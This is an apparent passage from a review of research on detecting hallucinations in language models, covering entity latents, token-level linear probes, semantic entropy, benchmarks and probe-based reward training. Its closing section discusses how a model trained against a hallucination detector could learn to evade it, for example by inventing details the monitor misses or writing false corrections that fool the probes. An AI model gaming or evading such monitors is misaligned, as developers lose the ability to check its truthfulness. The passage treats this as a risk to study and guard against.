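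Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal about individual answers too. They took an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, removed the questions it refused, and compared latents just before it gave right and wrong answers. This time they ranked latents by a *t*-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

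Here *m* is a latent's average activation, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of answers, where 1 marks right answers and 2 marks wrong ones. They again chose the latent with the best worst-case score across entity types. On new questions, this latent separated right from wrong answers with a modest AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation".

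One advantage of sparse autoencoders over probes is that researchers can read such passages. The case for using one is weaker for the known and unknown latents. The paper *Position* (2025) cites two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines at detecting known concepts or steering with them, and argues that they are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. Ferrando's team had already specified their concepts and had labelled examples, so a difference in means might have worked just as well.

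Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious challenge in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training data. To identify such errors, they stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as "associated" with the name if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers.

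Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for associated errors was only 0.69. When the team trained the model to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type, compared with only 33% when they did the same for associated errors. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. So a signal based on recognising names should work best for obscure names and give little warning when a model is wrong about someone famous.

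### Is this self-knowledge?

In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest models "can have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. The final version replaces "can" with "might", but the abstract on the ICLR website still says the work "shows that models can have self-knowledge".

The evidence better supports the more cautious wording. When the team asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the known latent pushed it slightly further towards "Yes", and steering with the unknown latent pushed it away from "Yes" for entities it did know. The team describes the effect on the model's expressed uncertainty as slight. The latents influence what the model says about its knowledge much less than they influence whether it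 refuses a factual question.

These latents may also represent only how familiar a name is, not whether the model knows facts about it. A model that can recall facts about a name has usually seen it many times, so a latent that tracked only familiarity would get high separation scores too. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test names that a model has seen often but knows few facts about. In Claude's answer about Karpathy, which comes close to such a case, the known-entity features were active although the model lacked the fact. Ferrando and colleagues warn that their result does not imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to how models recall facts.

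## Can invented names, dates and citations be flagged as a model writes them?

The entity paper tested questions that have one short answer. A long answer about a court case or a drug may contain dozens of names, dates and figures, some true and some invented, so judging the answer as a whole is of little use. In the 2025 paper, Obeso and colleagues trained detectors that score every token as the model writes.

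### Why entities and not whole claims

Earlier fact-checkers for long text, such as SAFE, split an answer into claims and search the web for evidence on each. One sentence can yield tens of claims, and each can take several searches. These systems also reword the claims, so their verdicts no longer correspond to particular tokens in the answer. They can't check a sentence until it is complete.

Obeso and colleagues labelled entities such as names and dates. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so every token in it can carry the same label, and a detector can flag it mid-sentence. They reasoned that a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity. The approach works less well when a model asserts a false link between real things. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real even if the person never joined it. The labelling system sometimes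 marked the whole phrase in such cases, so the detectors also learned from some errors that go beyond a single name or date.

### Making the training data

The team needed long answers full of checkable details. They started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. It contains 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. They also told the models to include as many specific details as possible, which probably produced more invented details than ordinary use would.

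Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a true detail counts as invented if it was too obscure for Claude to confirm.

To check Claude's labels, a person independently researched 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities that had been left unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that real hallucinations may be harder to check than altered Wikipedia facts. Claude labelled the long test answers as well as the training answers, so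 the results on long text measure agreement with Claude, which can differ from accuracy.

### Training the detectors

The simpler detector is a linear probe. It reads each token's activation about 95% of the way through the model's layers and estimates the probability *p* that the token belongs to an invented entity. The model has to compute the activation anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda, who supervised the project, described becoming "a big convert to probes" and pointed out that a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it.

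An entity's label covers all its tokens, but the error may sit in only one of them. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the true year is 2001, only the final "02" is wrong. The team therefore scored each entity by its highest-scoring token and trained the probe with a loss in two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token losses) + ω × (sum of entity losses)

If *p* is the probe's score for a token, the token loss is −log *p* when the label is "hallucinated" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is not. The entity loss applies the same formula to the highest *p* in the entity. Suppose the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" contain a hallucinated date and score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token losses add up to 6.3, nearly all of it from the low scores on the first three tokens, which are harmless. The entity loss is only 0.1 because it uses only the 0.9. If the date were correct, the same scores would give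 an entity loss of 2.3, so the probe also learns to give every token in a true entity a low score.

As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe's feedback shifts from every token to the most informative one. In the token part of the loss, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, which would otherwise outweigh them.

The stronger detector adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the layers below the probe. Training them changes the activations in ways that make the probe's task easier, but it can also change what the model writes. With the settings used for the main results, the adapters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 70.9% to 67.4%, and GPT-4.1, used as a judge, chose the adapted model's answers over the original's only 34% of the time.

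To remedy this, Arditi penalised KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities drift from the original's. With a strong penalty, the adapted model scored 71.2% on MMLU and the judge preferred it 53% of the time, while the detector's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The authors recommend this version.

### How well they worked

The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Researchers have the model write several answers or continuations from the same point, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

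semantic entropy = −Σ *q* log *q*

where *q* is the share of continuations in each group. If ten continuations all agree, the value is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings it is 0.69, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. For long answers, the team cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations, which is far too slow for live use. Semantic entropy also misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. In long text it may raise false alarms too, because several different true details could come next.

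The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The team kept HealthBench and MATH out of training. MATH solutions contain no entities to label, so the researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token and checked whether the final answer was right. The probes could not have done well on MATH simply by learning Claude's tendencies as a fact-checker, so the result suggests that they detect some broader sign of error.

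Simpler methods were more competitive on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where semantic entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe on mathematics, and token-level entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next token) outperformed the probe on TriviaQA. The probes' clearest advantage is on long text. Asking the models whether a sentence of theirs contained a hallucination also worked much worse on long answers (AUCs of 0.58 to 0.68) than on short ones (0.81 to 0.89).

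Linear probes trained only on short TriviaQA answers were worse at detecting hallucinations in long text than probes trained on long answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap stayed at about 0.10 AUC however many short examples the team added. When both kinds of probe were tested on short answers, those trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05. The need for long training examples is inconvenient because a page of biography takes much more work to label than a trivia answer.

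### What the error rates mean in use

On LongFact, the best detector caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. If a model's answers contained 1,000 entities and 100 were hallucinated, the detector would flag 72 of those and 90 of the 900 supported ones, so more than half of its 162 alarms would be false. If 300 were hallucinated, it would raise 216 correct alarms and 70 false ones. The detector is therefore much more useful for models or subjects with many errors.

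The team also tried stopping the model automatically on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, they replaced the answer with an admission of ignorance. The figures below convert their percentages for Llama-3.3-70B into counts per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 21 | 55 | 24 |
| With the monitor | 10 | 9 | 81 |

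The monitor removed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers and about half of the right ones. That could be acceptable to someone for whom acting on a wrong answer would do serious harm, but most users would find the system unhelpful. On easier questions, which the model usually gets right, the monitor would remove fewer errors for each right answer lost. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is not reliable enough for production.

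### What do the probes detect?

A model that makes up a date might carry some internal trace of having guessed, which another model reading the finished text can't access. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector with adapters on each of five models, then had each detector score text written by the other four models. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the detector's own model, so most of the signal must be recoverable from the text alone.

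A detector may work on another model's text partly because the model it is built on has learned the relevant facts. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, which would make sense if those models have learned more facts, but their adapters also had more trainable weights. Detectors may also pick up on how fabricated details tend to look. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text of references, without any model's activations, identified fabricated ones with an AUC of 0.83 on models left out of its training. The main clue was that fabricated references list fewer authors. The cross-model results do not show how much each factor contributes.

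In a later paper, *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) fed responses from six models to a separate "observer" model and trained a linear probe on the observer's activations to detect unsupported responses. The probe's AUC was 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer. Asking each observer directly whether a response was unsupported gave an AUC at least 0.17 lower. The probe works even on responses from models whose activations are not publicly available. But the task was to judge whether a response followed from documents that the observer could also read, which is easier than knowing whether a date in a biography is true.

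Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. For text written by Mistral 7B, using a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters worked slightly better in some configurations than using Mistral's own activations. The test contained only 57 such tokens, and the advantage disappeared with two simpler classifiers, so this is weak evidence that external models do better. The result is consistent with the finding that a detector need not use the activations of the model that wrote the text.

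Labels from one model can be used to train a probe on another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B performed about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as when trained on Mistral's own. Obeso and colleagues released their data for this reason, and *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used their LongFact annotations to compare linear probes with small neural networks.

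### How accurate are detectors now?

No common test ranks the detectors published since, and some popular tests are misleading. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put the correct answer into the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the wording scored an AUC of 0.98 without examining a model. On HaluBench, which doesn't have this flaw, two probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.91, while methods that needed no labels were close to chance. This supports Obeso and colleagues' decision to train on labelled examples. Their tests also avoid the flaw, because the models wrote the answers themselves.

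Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied documents, and called the benchmark unsolved. Five months later, Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 and above on it. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses for training and testing together, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 and limited how closely the probe could fit them.

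It is less clear how much activations add to what a model's output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output signals into one strong detector. Adding activations raised its AUC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Obeso and colleagues compared trained probes with individual uncertainty scores that were not trained on labels, so part of the probes' advantage may come from the training rather than from the activations. A fairer comparison would use a detector trained on output signals from long answers.

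Detectors can also be trained to find errors that a web search can't settle. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to mark faulty tokens in mathematical solutions. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most errors and raises few false alarms. Their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 64 on flawed solutions to one standard test, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size, scored 55. The small detector also wrongly flagged about 5% of tokens in flawless solutions.

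### Can detection lead to correction?

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering along a direction that tracks hallucination could correct a model's wrong answers. They steered seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, at six strengths, on trivia questions the models had answered wrongly, and not one answer became correct. They steered at only one layer and one token, so a broader intervention might do better. But there is also reason to expect failure, since a signal that an answer is wrong does not contain the right answer.

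Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success by making the model review flagged statements. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, generated answers to LongFact++ prompts with Gemma-3-12B and labeled them using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They trained one probe to locate entities and another to classify each as hallucinated or not. When the second probe flagged a hallucination, the model had to keep, retract or correct the statement. Two more probes scored its retractions and corrections, and the team used those scores as rewards in further training.

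The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model inventing less in the first place.
- 35 points came from placing retractions and corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

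A user who downloaded the trained model and ran it without the probes would see about 10% fewer hallucinations. The largest part of the overall reduction does not come entirely from training, because the untrained model's inserted corrections already prevented 24.9% of later hallucinations, according to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*. Some of the effect may come from caution, since answers with inserted corrections contained about 7% fewer checkable claims.

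In use, 85% of the monitor's alarms were correct, and it caught 56% of the hallucinations. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

A model trained to score low on a hallucination detector could learn to keep inventing things in a way the detector misses, and the developer would then lose the monitor too. Prasad and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model read the text that the model in training produced, and ran the reward probes on that copy. The model in training therefore could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write false corrections convincing enough for the probes to miss.

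The evidence is encouraging. According to Gemini's checks using web search, the share of successful corrections and retractions rose during training, and the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as they had before training. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so a model that exploited errors Gemini misses would have evaded both. The training lasted only 360 steps on one model, and the authors accept that further optimisation could produce evasion. They sensibly did not use the two monitoring probes as rewards, since training puts less pressure on a model to evade a detector that plays no part in it.
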